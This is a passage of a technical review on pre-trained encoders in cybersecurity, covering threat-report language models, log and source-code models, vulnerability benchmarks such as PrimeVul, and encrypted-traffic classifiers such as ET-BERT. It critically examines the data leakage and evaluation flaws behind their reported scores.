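Recent tests suggest that newer models are more robust, although the tests disagree about SigLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found SigLIP 2 more robust than CLIP in nearly all its tests of classification under distribution shift. A version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 differs from CLIP in its data, loss and training tasks, so the comparison does not show why it did better.

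*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models prefer an image's true caption to one with a changed object, colour or number. A CLIP model preferred the true caption 95.5% of the time when the object changed, 82.7% when the colour changed and 66.5% when the number changed. The original SigLIP scored between 46.6% and 49.3%, about the same as guessing, and SigLIP 2 did better but still trailed CLIP. The paper suggests that the cause is SigLIP's loss, which never compares captions with one another, but a fault in how the test ran the model seems at least as likely. SigLIP finds the right MS-COCO photograph for a caption about half the time, which would be nearly impossible if it could not recognise the objects in captions.

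CLIP also has weaknesses that the altered ImageNet sets hardly test. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 cases in which CLIP relied on the wrong feature. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it did much worse with ambiguous class names such as "crane" and with writing in the image. Larger versions made fewer of these mistakes, and more detailed prompts helped, especially with writing.

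## Security reports, system logs and program code, from 2020

Pre-training is supposed to help when labels are scarce and when new data differ from old data. Computer security has both problems, though raw data are plentiful. In *DrSec*, Sharif, Datta and colleagues (2024) used records of 2.55 billion events from 91 million running programs, collected over three months, but had expert labels for only 757 alerts. An analyst can investigate about three alerts an hour, while a large company may receive tens of thousands a week, most of them false.

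Attackers also keep changing their techniques. *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Valentim and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of sorting web attacks into 15 types. Every method scored above 84% on a random sample of attacks, but none scored above 68.1% on attacks based on more recently published threats.

### Threat reports

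Security analysts describe new malware and software flaws in reports, blog posts and short alerts. BERT's training text contains little of the vocabulary they use, and a general model may represent "virus" as a disease term. Continued pre-training addresses this by training a finished model further with masked language modelling on text from the field, before any fine-tuning.

Bayer, Kuehn and colleagues (2024) did this for *CySecBERT*. They started from the weights of BERT base and used 528 million tokens from security blogs, research papers, Twitter posts and a US government database of software flaws. These are the F1 scores after fine-tuning:

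| Task | BERT | CySecBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Is this post about security? | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| Would this post help experts during the Microsoft Exchange breach? | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Find software names | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Find software versions | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Find how complex an attack is | 33.2 | 34.7 |

The gains are small, and the largest, on the Microsoft Exchange task, is probably overstated. Bayer and colleagues tried seven training settings and chose between them partly by their scores on that task, where two of the seven scored below plain BERT. The pre-training text also included posts about the Exchange breach.

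Continued pre-training can erase some of what a model learned earlier. CySecBERT averaged 54.7 on SuperGLUE's general language tasks, compared with 60.1 for BERT, even though Bayer and colleagues had used a fifth of BERT's learning rate to limit this effect.

Threat reports also contain strings that are not language, such as hashes. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file so that analysts can recognise the file again. An MD5 hash has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Any change to the file changes the hash unpredictably, so neither the surrounding sentence nor the rest of the hash helps a model predict a hidden character. The model does best by giving each of the 16 possible characters a probability of 1/16, for a penalty of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. More training cannot reduce this penalty unless the model memorises particular hashes.

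Jang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me*, found 2,651 MD5 hashes per million words in their threat reports, compared with fewer than one in Wikipedia. Their remedy has two parts. The training program never hides tokens in hashes, internet addresses made of numbers, Bitcoin addresses or the official ID numbers of software flaws. It still hides parts of web links and email addresses, because people choose the words in those, and a misleading link can be a sign of an attack. The model also learns to say which kind of string, if any, each token belongs to:

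loss = masked-token loss + 0.1 × string-type loss

Jang and colleagues started from RoBERTa base and gave it 500 further updates with each of several methods. In the last column below, the model had to fill in hidden security terms that stood within 20 tokens of a hash or another string that the remedy leaves unmasked:

| Further training | Names in malware reports (F1) | Events in security news (F1) | Malware behaviour (accuracy) | Terms near hashes (accuracy) |
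|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 50.4 | 80.2 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary masking | 64.8 | 51.0 | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| Strings replaced with a label such as "URL" | 66.4 | 54.4 | 82.7 | 43.8 |
| Jang and colleagues' remedy | 66.7 | 54.4 | 82.5 | 46.4 |

The remedy did better than ordinary masking, but on the three downstream tasks it only tied with the simpler method of replacing each string. It did better than replacement near hashes, but that comparison somewhat favours the remedy because the replacement model's further training included no real hashes.

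Jang and colleagues then used the remedy to train a final model, CyBERTuned, on more text and for longer. It scored highest on five of six security tasks. SecureBERT, which also starts from RoBERTa's weights, scored highest on the sixth. Plain RoBERTa beat CySecBERT on four of the six, although it had no special training in security. RoBERTa's better general pre-training may explain this. CySecBERT's tokens also don't record capital letters, which may have lowered its scores because capitals help identify names.

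### System logs

Many companies install software that records what every program on their computers does. DrSec turns these records into a language of its own. A program's record begins with tokens that describe the program and the program that started it. Each event then adds a token for its type and further tokens for its details. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a short session of Microsoft Word:

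| What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Explorer, the Windows file manager, started Word | For each program: its hash, whether its signature is valid, its reputation, its user group |
| Word asked to be told about clipboard changes | Event type, function called |
| Word created a file | Event type, kind of access |
| Word connected to a Microsoft server | Event type, port, domain name, popularity of the domain, ending of the domain name, protocol |

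The whole session takes 18 tokens. DrSec's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens covers 98.7% of the events and details in the data, and rarer values share generic tokens. Each common hash is a single token, so hiding one works much like hiding a word. The model can infer from a program's behaviour that the missing token probably stands for Microsoft Word. This avoids the problem with threat reports, where a hash is a string of unpredictable pieces.

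DrSec uses RoBERTa's design and masked training task, but its vocabulary is entirely different, so it apparently started from random weights. Sharif and colleagues tested whether its embeddings could identify 94 unfamiliar versions of known programs. For each one, they found the nearest embedding among 2,887 known programs. Without any fine-tuning, this gave the right program 66% of the time, compared with 27% for TF-IDF, an older method that counts tokens and gives rare ones more weight.

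The second test was to separate real alerts from false alarms. Sharif and colleagues scored each method by average precision, which averages precision (the share of flagged alerts that are real) across all levels of recall (the share of real alerts found). DrSec scored 75.1 out of 100. A classifier that used 85 expert-written detection rules scored 64.3, TF-IDF 60.8 and DeepCase, an earlier self-supervised system, 57.0. Assuming 20 minutes per alert, an analyst using DrSec would spend 125 minutes on false alarms to find 80% of the real alerts, compared with at least 330 minutes using the other methods. But the test contained just 258 alerts, with about ten false alarms for every real one, so these scores depend on very few real attacks.

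When Sharif and colleagues pre-trained the same network on about 1/438 as many programs, its score fell from 75.1 to 52.4. The smaller collection came from two computers and was presumably much less varied, so the drop may not be due to quantity alone. With full pre-training but only half of the labelled alerts, DrSec scored 55.9 and the classifier based on expert rules scored 47.3. Pre-training therefore helped when labels were scarce but did not make up for the missing ones.

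Sharif and colleagues also tested whether intruders could hide by adding harmless-looking events to a program's record. This concealed 80% of the real alerts from DrSec and 93% from DeepCase. Hiding from DrSec took more effort, since a typical successful attempt had to add 84% more events to the record, compared with 9% for DeepCase.

Microsoft's SecEncoder works directly on log text instead of converting events into a special grammar. In *SecEncoder*, Bulut, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained it from random weights on 270GB of logs, or 77 billion tokens, and built its vocabulary from logs as well. One line from a Linux log takes 36 tokens in BERT's vocabulary and 25 in SecEncoder's, which keeps "USER" whole instead of splitting it into "US" and "ER" as BERT's does.

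Many log formats put quotation marks and other separators around every value. These are so easy to predict that the model learns very little from them, so Bulut and colleagues hid only the content when training SecEncoder. Jang and colleagues instead removed targets that were too hard to predict.

Bulut and colleagues, all at Microsoft, compared the company's own model, SecEncoder, with BERT large, DeBERTaV3 large and an OpenAI embedding model. Some of the test data are private. When they fine-tuned only the last layer of each encoder to detect unusual activity, the best SecEncoder averaged an F1 of 0.84 over seven datasets and BERT large averaged 0.75. The whole difference comes from one dataset, the logs of a supercomputer, on which SecEncoder scored 0.98 and BERT large 0.29. On the other six, BERT large averaged 0.83 and SecEncoder 0.81.

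SecEncoder did better when a separate network learned from its fixed embeddings, averaging an F1 of 0.88 compared with 0.78 for BERT large. It was hardly better than the general models at finding logs with the same format as a given log. Bulut and colleagues did not continue BERT's training on their logs, so their results cannot show whether starting from random weights was worthwhile.

The model was much less accurate at its own training task under distribution shift. The version with 350 million parameters correctly filled in 90% of hidden tokens in new logs of familiar kinds, but only 36% in logs from other sources. The largest version, with 1.1 billion parameters, did worst, at 69% and 17%. This weakness matters in practice because new software and new kinds of attack produce unfamiliar logs.

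### Source code

Programs are made of functions, short pieces of code that each do one job, and an encoder can process a function as it processes a sentence. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built *CodeBERT* for this purpose. *PTM4Tag+* (2024) explains that CodeBERT has RoBERTa's design and learned from program code and its descriptions by predicting hidden tokens and spotting replaced ones. Its pre-training started from RoBERTa's weights. To detect security flaws, researchers fine-tune the model on functions labelled as vulnerable or safe.

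The labels usually come from the history of open-source projects. When developers fix a flaw, a program labels the old version of every function they changed as vulnerable and the new version as safe. But developers often tidy up other code at the same time, so the program also labels harmless functions as vulnerable.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a widely used dataset, really were. Exact copies of 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul also appeared in its training data, as did 18.9% of those in CVEFixes, another dataset. Random splitting caused a further leak, because a detector could train on later code and be tested on earlier code, or train on one part of a fix and be tested on another part of it.

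Ding and colleagues built a new dataset, PrimeVul, to avoid these problems. They accepted a function as vulnerable only if it was the only one that the fix changed, or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. Manual checks found these labels 86% and 92% correct. They removed copies, trained on the oldest 80% of the code and tested on the newest 10%. These are the F1 scores of five models:

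| Model | Parameters | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 60 million | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 7 billion | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| StarCoder2 | 7 billion | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |

PrimeVul changed the labels, the handling of duplicate functions and the train-test split together, so the table doesn't show which had inflated the old scores most. PrimeVul also has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. However, giving vulnerable functions more weight in training barely helped.

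Accuracy alone would have hidden the failure. About 97.3% of PrimeVul's test functions are safe, so a program that labels every function safe is 97.3% accurate, slightly better than CodeBERT's 96.9%. Ding and colleagues therefore also measured the share of flaws a detector misses when false alarms are limited to 0.5% of safe functions. CodeBERT missed 89%, which means it found about 78 of the test set's 695 flaws while raising up to 126 false alarms.

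They then gave the models pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its corrected version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model had to judge both correctly:

| Model | Both right | Called both vulnerable | Called both safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1.8% | 11.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4, with two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4, writing out its reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% |
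| Random guesses | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% |

Random guessing scored better because the models usually gave the same answer for the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. A fix may add only one check on the size of an input, and CodeBERT apparently classified functions by their resemblance to typical vulnerable code. BERT learned similar shortcuts from MNLI.

These results show that a pre-trained model cannot learn a reliable rule from this kind of data, even when the labels are mostly right. Ding and colleagues did not train the same networks from random weights, so the results do not show that pre-training was useless. Models have struggled with new projects as well as new dates. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier study, DiverseVul, in which this happened with code from projects outside the training data.

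### Compiled code

A compiler usually turns source code into machine instructions before a program runs, discarding most of the names and data types. Malware analysts often have only these instructions, and several teams have redesigned BERT to handle them. For example, jTrans uses a special representation for jumps between instructions, and StateFormer learns to predict the values that a program computes.

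Li, Gao and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Custom Transformers for Binary Analysis*, tested whether such changes help. In this study, which they presented at the RAID security conference in 2025, they compared customised models with a plain BERT. The plain model did not use Google's weights. Li and colleagues trained BERT's design on the machine instructions of 33 open-source projects, with masked language modelling as its only task. The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning on two of the four downstream tasks:

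| Model | Parameters | Data types | Function names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87 million | 90.4 | 55.4 |
| jTrans | 88 million | 90.8 | 56.7 |
| StateFormer | not given | 89.0 | 58.5 |
| Trex | not given | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| Plain BERT, larger | 156 million | 93.6 | 61.9 |
| jTrans, larger | 156 million | 91.3 | 58.8 |

Plain BERT recovered data types slightly better than StateFormer, which was designed for that task. After fine-tuning, no customised model clearly beat plain BERT on the other two tasks, which were finding functions compiled from the same source code and grouping programs by the problem they solve. Li and colleagues conclude that plain BERT is as good or better on all four tasks. That is a little too strong for function names, where three customised models of the standard size were ahead by 1.3 to 3.1 points, although a larger plain BERT beat them all.

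Some of the special training tasks may be too hard to learn. After training to predict computed values, StateFormer got only 13% right, while a plain BERT that was only fine-tuned for the task got 14%. Fine-tuning mattered more. In the search for matching functions, no model did well before fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues credit the later improvement mainly to their contrastive loss. Morand and colleagues found something similar in web search.

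For three of the four tasks, the comparison provides little evidence of how the models perform on unfamiliar software. Li and colleagues split the functions from the 33 projects at random, so most test functions probably came from projects that were also in the training data. The programs grouped by problem were short answers to programming exercises.

### Attack data paired with text

Huang and colleagues tried to improve results on later attacks by borrowing an idea from CLIP. Their data are the requests and replies that a web browser and a server exchange during an attack. The same attack can take many forms in this traffic, but written descriptions of it change much less over time, so the researchers trained a model to place attack data close to the matching descriptions.

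Training has two stages:

1. A text encoder learns from descriptions of known flaws by contrastive learning, in which two descriptions of the same type of attack count as a matching pair.
2. The text encoder stays frozen while a second encoder learns to turn each piece of attack data into the embedding of its description. The loss is the squared distance between the two embeddings.

Both encoders start from a 110-million-parameter text-embedding model based on T5, a Google transformer, rather than from BERT or RoBERTa. To classify a new attack, the program compares the attack's embedding with those of short phrases such as "SQL injection attack" and picks the nearest phrase, as CLIP does when choosing between "a dog" and "a cat".

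Huang and colleagues trained on threats published before 2023 and tested on later ones. They also wrote prompts for three language models to generate an artificial test set. The last column averages F1 over the 15 types, so that rare types count as much as common ones:

| Method | Accuracy, later attacks | Accuracy, artificial attacks | Average F1, later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example, general text embeddings | 48.9 | 8.1 | 20.9 |
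| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 62.3 | 20.6 | 26.0 |
| TF-IDF with a standard classifier | 65.7 | 16.0 | 29.8 |
| Attack data paired with text | 68.1 | 24.4 | 30.1 |

Pairing attack data with text gave the best result in every column, but the improvement over word counts on real attacks was only 2.4 points of accuracy and 0.3 points of F1. Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune their starting model in the ordinary way for comparison, so part of this improvement may come from using a different starting model. The 83,826 test attacks relate to only 434 threats, so many are presumably near-repeats, and a few common threats could account for a gap of this size. Fine-tuned CodeBERT did even worse than TF-IDF, which has no pre-training. Huang and colleagues suspect that CodeBERT fitted its older training examples too closely.

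### Flaw-finding by general-purpose models

GPT-4 did poorly on PrimeVul, but general-purpose models in the GPT style have since helped people find serious flaws in widely used software. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) that the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

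Pre-training accounts for some of the improvement, because these models learn most of what they know about programming languages and common mistakes from it. But several other things have changed since GPT-4, including the use of reinforcement learning to train models further, which explains much of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

Accuracy also depends on how people prompt the model. In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT-4 with the same pre-trained weights judged 5.1% of pairs correctly when it answered straight away and 12.9% when it first wrote out its reasoning.

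Models tested on PrimeVul also saw only one function at a time. Ding and colleagues warn that even a person may be unable to tell whether a function is safe this way, because the answer can depend on whether another part of the program has already checked its input. An agent auditing real software can read those other parts and run tests. The researchers in charge can also discard its false alarms before they report anything, whereas every false alarm on PrimeVul counts against the model.

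The PHP audits therefore cannot show how much pre-training contributed. A fair test would give one pre-trained model the same programs to audit before and after reinforcement learning, with and without tools, and count the real flaws it found and its false alarms each time.

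## Encrypted network traffic, from 2020

Unlike threat reports, logs and source code, most network traffic is encrypted, so analysts cannot read it. By October 2024, more than 93% of the pages opened in Google's Chrome browser used encryption, as Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025). Network operators still want to know which website, app or piece of malware produced a stream of data, for example to block an attack.

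Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which contains its destination and its place among the other packets, and a payload, which holds the content. The packets that two programs exchange in one session form a connection. TLS, the usual encryption for the web, scrambles most of the payload. An observer can still see the header, the size and timing of each packet, and part of the opening exchange in which the programs agree on settings.

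*PERT* (2020) describes itself as the first work to apply this kind of pre-training to encrypted traffic. It trained an encoder on the bytes of unlabelled payloads, then reused that encoder for classification.

### ET-BERT

In *ET-BERT*, Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2022) copied BERT more closely. Their network has the same dimensions as BERT base and treats each pair of neighbouring bytes as a token. The pairs overlap, so the bytes a, b, c and d become the tokens ab, bc and cd. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 65,536 possible pairs.

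The model reads bursts instead of passages of text. A burst is a run of packets that one side sends before the other replies. Pre-training hides 15% of the tokens in a burst, following BERT's 80-10-10 rule. In the second task, which replaces next-sentence prediction, the model receives two half-bursts and predicts whether they came from the same burst.

Lin and colleagues pre-trained ET-BERT on about 30GB of unlabelled traffic and fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 packets per class. It identified which of 120 websites a single packet came from with 97.4% accuracy. On traffic from Tor, which hides users' activity with relays and layers of encryption, it identified the app 99.2% of the time.

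Good encryption makes bytes look random, so these results need an explanation. Lin and colleagues argued that real ciphers are imperfectly random and that ET-BERT finds the remaining patterns. They ran 15 randomness tests on each of five ciphers and mistakenly took a p-value of 1 to mean perfect randomness. For truly random data, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5% should be below 0.05. Four of their 75 p-values (5.3%) were below 0.05, about what perfect ciphers would produce.

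Another clue was that ET-BERT was 99.2% accurate on Tor traffic with one packet but only 83.1% accurate with five packets from the same connection. The five-packet version had fewer training examples, but it is still strange for a model to do so much better with less information.

### How sequence numbers give away the answer

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found a simpler explanation. Lin and colleagues had split the packets at random, so packets from one connection could end up in both the training and test sets. They had removed the addresses and port numbers that identify a connection, but not its sequence numbers.

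Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side of a connection picks a random starting number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. It then counts up by one for every byte it sends. Suppose two websites each send three packets of 1,400 bytes:

| Website | Sequence number | Set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200,000,000 | Training |
| A | 3,200,001,400 | Test |
| A | 3,200,002,800 | Training |
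| B | 811,000,000 | Training |
| B | 811,001,400 | Test |
| B | 811,002,800 | Training |

A classifier can label both test packets correctly by finding the training packet with the nearest sequence number, without learning anything about either website. Packets also carry an acknowledgement number, which tracks the other side's sequence number. The chance that an unrelated connection's two starting numbers both fall within the same million-wide ranges is about 1 in 18 million, so the pair almost uniquely identifies a connection. This method doesn't work on a real network because the next visit to website A starts from new random numbers.

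Zhao and colleagues checked whether ET-BERT relied on this by scrambling the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps. All four versions below used the 120 websites and a split by packet:

| Version of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% |
| Numbers scrambled in the test set only | 19.5% |
| Numbers scrambled in training and test sets | 52.2% |
| Numbers intact, no pre-training | 97.1% |

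A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, also did well on this split, scoring 92.6% from header fields excluding addresses. The fields it used most were the sequence and acknowledgement numbers. A score above 90% on this split is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything about websites.

### Splitting by connection

The remedy is to put all the packets of a connection in the same set. Zhao and colleagues did this for ET-BERT and four later models. TrafficFormer and netFound also adapt BERT, while YaTC and NetMamba arrange the bytes of a connection like an image. Pcap-Encoder is Zhao and colleagues' own model. The table gives accuracy at naming the website from one packet:

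| Model | Split by packet, fine-tuned | Split by connection, fine-tuned | Split by connection, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The collapse resembles that of software-flaw detectors on PrimeVul. It probably overstates the effect of the leak somewhat, because Zhao and colleagues also reduced every class in the new training set to the size of the smallest. But the scrambling test changed only the numbers and timestamps, and produced a fall of the same order.

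The low frozen scores suggest that pre-training taught most of these models very little about websites. In ET-BERT's frozen embeddings, 71% of packets had no packet from the same website among their five nearest neighbors. After fine-tuning on the leaky split, all five neighbors came from the same website for 97% of packets.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the 97.1% score without pre-training that ET-BERT's pre-training is "mostly useless". Their experiment is too weak to support this, because any network can learn the shortcut in the leaky split, which left nothing for pre-training to improve. They did not repeat the comparison with a split by connection. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite in a test with at most 100 packets per class, where F1 fell from 94.0 to 56.4 without pre-training. That test also appears to have split by packet, and its accuracies are consistent with a test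 set of only 170 packets. Neither result is good evidence of how much pre-training would help in a fair test.

### Pcap-Encoder and the simple classifiers

Pcap-Encoder starts from the text model T5 and is designed to ignore the encrypted payload. It first learns to compress a packet into one embedding and reconstruct the packet from it. It then learns to answer questions about the header, such as "Is the packet's IP checksum correct?" A program can compute the answers from the packet, so this stage needs no human labels either.

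Its frozen score of 71.0% is far above the others, but Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did better still. They gave these classifiers header fields that network experts had chosen. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The table gives F1 averaged over classes:

| Method | 120 websites | 120 websites, no IP addresses | 16 apps | 16 apps, no IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
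| Pcap-Encoder, frozen | 63.7 | 13.0 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 | 82.1 | 73.2 |

The random forest was also the fastest method, and the slowest pre-trained model took about 2,000 times as long to classify the same data.

Most of Pcap-Encoder's lead over the other pre-trained models in classifying websites came from IP addresses, which those models mostly remove or scramble. Without the addresses, its average F1 was 13.0, lower than a frozen TrafficFormer's 24.0. An IP address helps identify a website that stays on one server, but is much less useful when many websites share a server or when a website moves.

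Scores for single packets are also not comparable with scores for whole connections. When Zhao and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models several packets from each connection, still keeping connections separate, accuracy on the 120 websites rose from 28.0% to 55.3% for ET-BERT, from 36.6% to 77.3% for YaTC and from 39.9% to 90.8% for netFound. A packet from the middle of a connection may contain almost only encrypted data, while the first few packets include part of the opening exchange.

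### Do encrypted bytes contain any pattern?

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested Lin and colleagues' explanation directly. They took ten websites from each of two modern datasets, then trained and tested ET-BERT and YaTC with different parts of the data hidden or replaced. The table gives average accuracy over several ways of preparing the packets, and guessing would give 10%:

| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
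|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 90% |
| Addresses and ports scrambled | 51% | 62% |
| Encrypted payload only | 12% | 30% |
| Payload replaced with random bytes | 12% | 30% |
| Payload replaced with one repeated byte | 12% | 39% |

Replacing the encrypted bytes with random ones made no difference, so neither model was using their content. YaTC was using the payload's length, which shows up in its image-like input, and it did better once the distracting bytes were removed. ET-BERT's input runs the packets together, and the model could not use even the length.

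Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found that much of the traffic in older "encrypted" datasets is unencrypted. This was true of 98.9% of connections in the VPN dataset, 94.7% in a malware dataset and 89.3% in the Tor dataset. The ET-BERT paper had used all three. These shares count connections, so many short unencrypted ones can outweigh a few long encrypted ones, but the datasets still contain plenty of readable text for a model to find. The dataset of 120 websites is a better test because it was fully encrypted.

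*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examines frozen embeddings without starting from a classification task. Across four models and five datasets, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of random connections was 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. Replacing the payload greatly changed the embeddings of ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba, which is worrying if the payload is mostly noise.

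They also found that frozen scores can understate the information in a model's embeddings, because a simple classifier may not be able to use it easily. A fixed transformation that made the values in NetMamba's embeddings less correlated raised such a classifier's F1 by 0.35 on one dataset, though by only 0.03 on another.

Beltiukov and colleagues say that ET-BERT ignores headers, which conflicts with the scrambling test. Lin and colleagues' own description of ET-BERT resolves most of the conflict. They removed the IP header and the port numbers but kept the rest of the TCP header, including the sequence numbers.

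### A reply in November 2026

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, accept the criticism of the leaky split but argue that earlier models had been pre-trained badly. They began by measuring how much one byte reveals about another, using mutual information:

I = Σ P(x, y) log₂ ( P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ), summed over all pairs of byte values

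P(x, y) is how often the values x and y occur together at a given distance. If two bytes are independent, the logarithm is zero and so is I. If a byte takes two values equally often and the next byte always equals it, I is 1 bit.

In encrypted data, mutual information between bytes was close to zero at every distance. In the unencrypted parts of the payload it was much higher, and highest between neighbouring bytes, as one would expect from fields with a fixed format.

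Liu and colleagues then tested whether those parts help to identify websites. Their best model was 90.35% accurate with the first five packets of a connection. Shuffling the payload bytes of the first packet cut this to 61.14%, while shuffling those of the other four left it at 89.04%. The first packet contains the server's opening message, which lists its encryption settings in plaintext.

ET-BERT's training task makes poor use of this structure. If the program hides the token bc, the model can still read b from ab and c from cd. With 15% of tokens chosen at random, both neighbours are left unselected 72% of the time, so the model can usually copy the answer without learning how different bytes are related. YaTC hides whole patches of neighbouring bytes, but it predicts their values as quantities, which rewards guessing an average.

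Liu and colleagues built three models to fix this. ByteBERT keeps ET-BERT's network design and training schedule but makes every byte its own token. TrafficDCNet predicts the next byte and learns how to group bytes as it goes. AlignTraffic joins the two and adds a contrastive loss, much like CLIP's, in which a matching pair consists of the two encoders' embeddings of the same traffic. It also keeps predicting hidden bytes. These are average F1 scores for whole connections on the 120 websites, with addresses and ports hidden:

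| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 |
| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 |
| TrafficDCNet | 58.8 | 86.0 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 |
| Best simple classifier | | 58.5 |

The most informative comparison here is between ET-BERT and ByteBERT, which differ in little except their tokens. It is good evidence that ET-BERT's overlapping pairs were a mistake.

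Across four tasks, AlignTraffic beat the simple classifiers by 5.97 to 30.70 points of average F1. The largest gap, shown in the table, comes partly from rare websites. In accuracy, AlignTraffic led by only 12 points on that task, with 90.4% against 78.1%. Liu and colleagues did not compare AlignTraffic with netFound, which had an average F1 of 89.7 in Zhao and colleagues' test of whole connections from the same dataset. netFound could use up to 72 packets and AlignTraffic only five, so the two scores do not show which is better, but AlignTraffic may be less of an advance than its margin over simple classifiers suggests.

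AlignTraffic also outperformed a system in commercial use on traffic from two cities that were not in its training data. Its average F1 was 96.1 in Beijing, compared with 95.4 for the commercial system, and 88.7 in Xi'an, compared with 84.0. The data are private, and two of the paper's four authors work at Huawei.

The model fails when the opening exchange is missing or hidden. On single packets from the 120 websites, AlignTraffic's average F1 was 25.0 and ByteBERT's was 37.2, while the best simple classifier reached 63.7. On Tor traffic, where the app's own opening exchange is encrypted, AlignTraffic scored 25.8 and ET-BERT 19.3. Lin and colleagues had reported 99.2 for ET-BERT on Tor. The new test used only 68 connections, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a gap of 80 points.

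### What pre-training adds

Liu and colleagues did not compare AlignTraffic with the same network trained from random weights, so its lead over simple classifiers could come from the network as much as from the pre-training. Huang, Li and Yang (2026) made this comparison in *ProtoTab*.

ProtoTab never reads the payload. It turns the first 20 packets of a connection into a table, with one row per packet and 23 columns for header fields and the time since the previous packet. Huang and colleagues left out IP addresses, temporary port numbers and raw sequence numbers. Attention works along the rows and down the columns, and pre-training hides some cells and predicts them from the rest. The unlabelled data came from one day on an internet link between Japan and the United States, and the labelled data from four other collections. One of them is CipherSpectrum, which Wickramasinghe and colleagues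 had built from modern encrypted web traffic. These are the average F1 scores with connections kept separate:

| Method | CipherSpectrum | 120 websites | VPN apps | Malware and ordinary apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on the same table | 71.2 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 90.7 |
| Best byte-based model, pre-trained on the same traffic | 62.6 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 96.9 |
| ProtoTab, no pre-training | 81.7 | 79.1 | 54.6 | 95.9 |
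| ProtoTab, pre-trained and frozen | 51.8 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 89.0 |
| ProtoTab, pre-trained and fine-tuned | 89.3 | 83.8 | 68.5 | 98.4 |

Pre-training added 7.6 points on CipherSpectrum and 4.7 on the 120 websites, the two datasets that are properly encrypted. This is the clearest evidence that pre-training on unlabelled traffic helps, but pre-training mattered less than the choice of input. Even without it, ProtoTab beat the best byte-based model by 19.1 and 14.3 points on those datasets. The frozen version did worse than XGBoost on all four datasets, so pre-training gave the network a better starting point but did not produce embeddings that work well on their own.

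The choice of what to predict also mattered. When Huang and colleagues put random fields such as sequence numbers back into both the input and the prediction task, the frozen score on CipherSpectrum dropped from 51.8 to 13.8. Because the fields were added to both, the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from trying to predict them. Jang and colleagues had run into a similar problem with hashes in threat reports.

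All of ProtoTab's labelled training and test data came from the same collections, so its gains are for familiar kinds of traffic. Choi (2026) tested *FlowCLIP* on later traffic instead. It applies CLIP's loss to pairs of a connection and the domain name it went to, such as mail.google.com. Its traffic encoder receives only the size, direction and timing of up to 30 packets. Choi trained the encoder on one week of traffic from an internet provider, froze it, and added a simple classifier for 1,915 groups of domain names. This combination beat XGBoost in each of the next three weeks, on more than 33 million connections a week.

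This is a much harder test than a random split, and the frozen encoder passed it. But the domain names used in pre-training are nearly the same as the labels in the final task. They are more direct supervision than CLIP's captions, where the model still has to learn which words describe the picture. FlowCLIP's lead is therefore better evidence of how long traffic patterns last than of what a model can learn from unlabelled traffic.

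## Image encoders in security, from 2022

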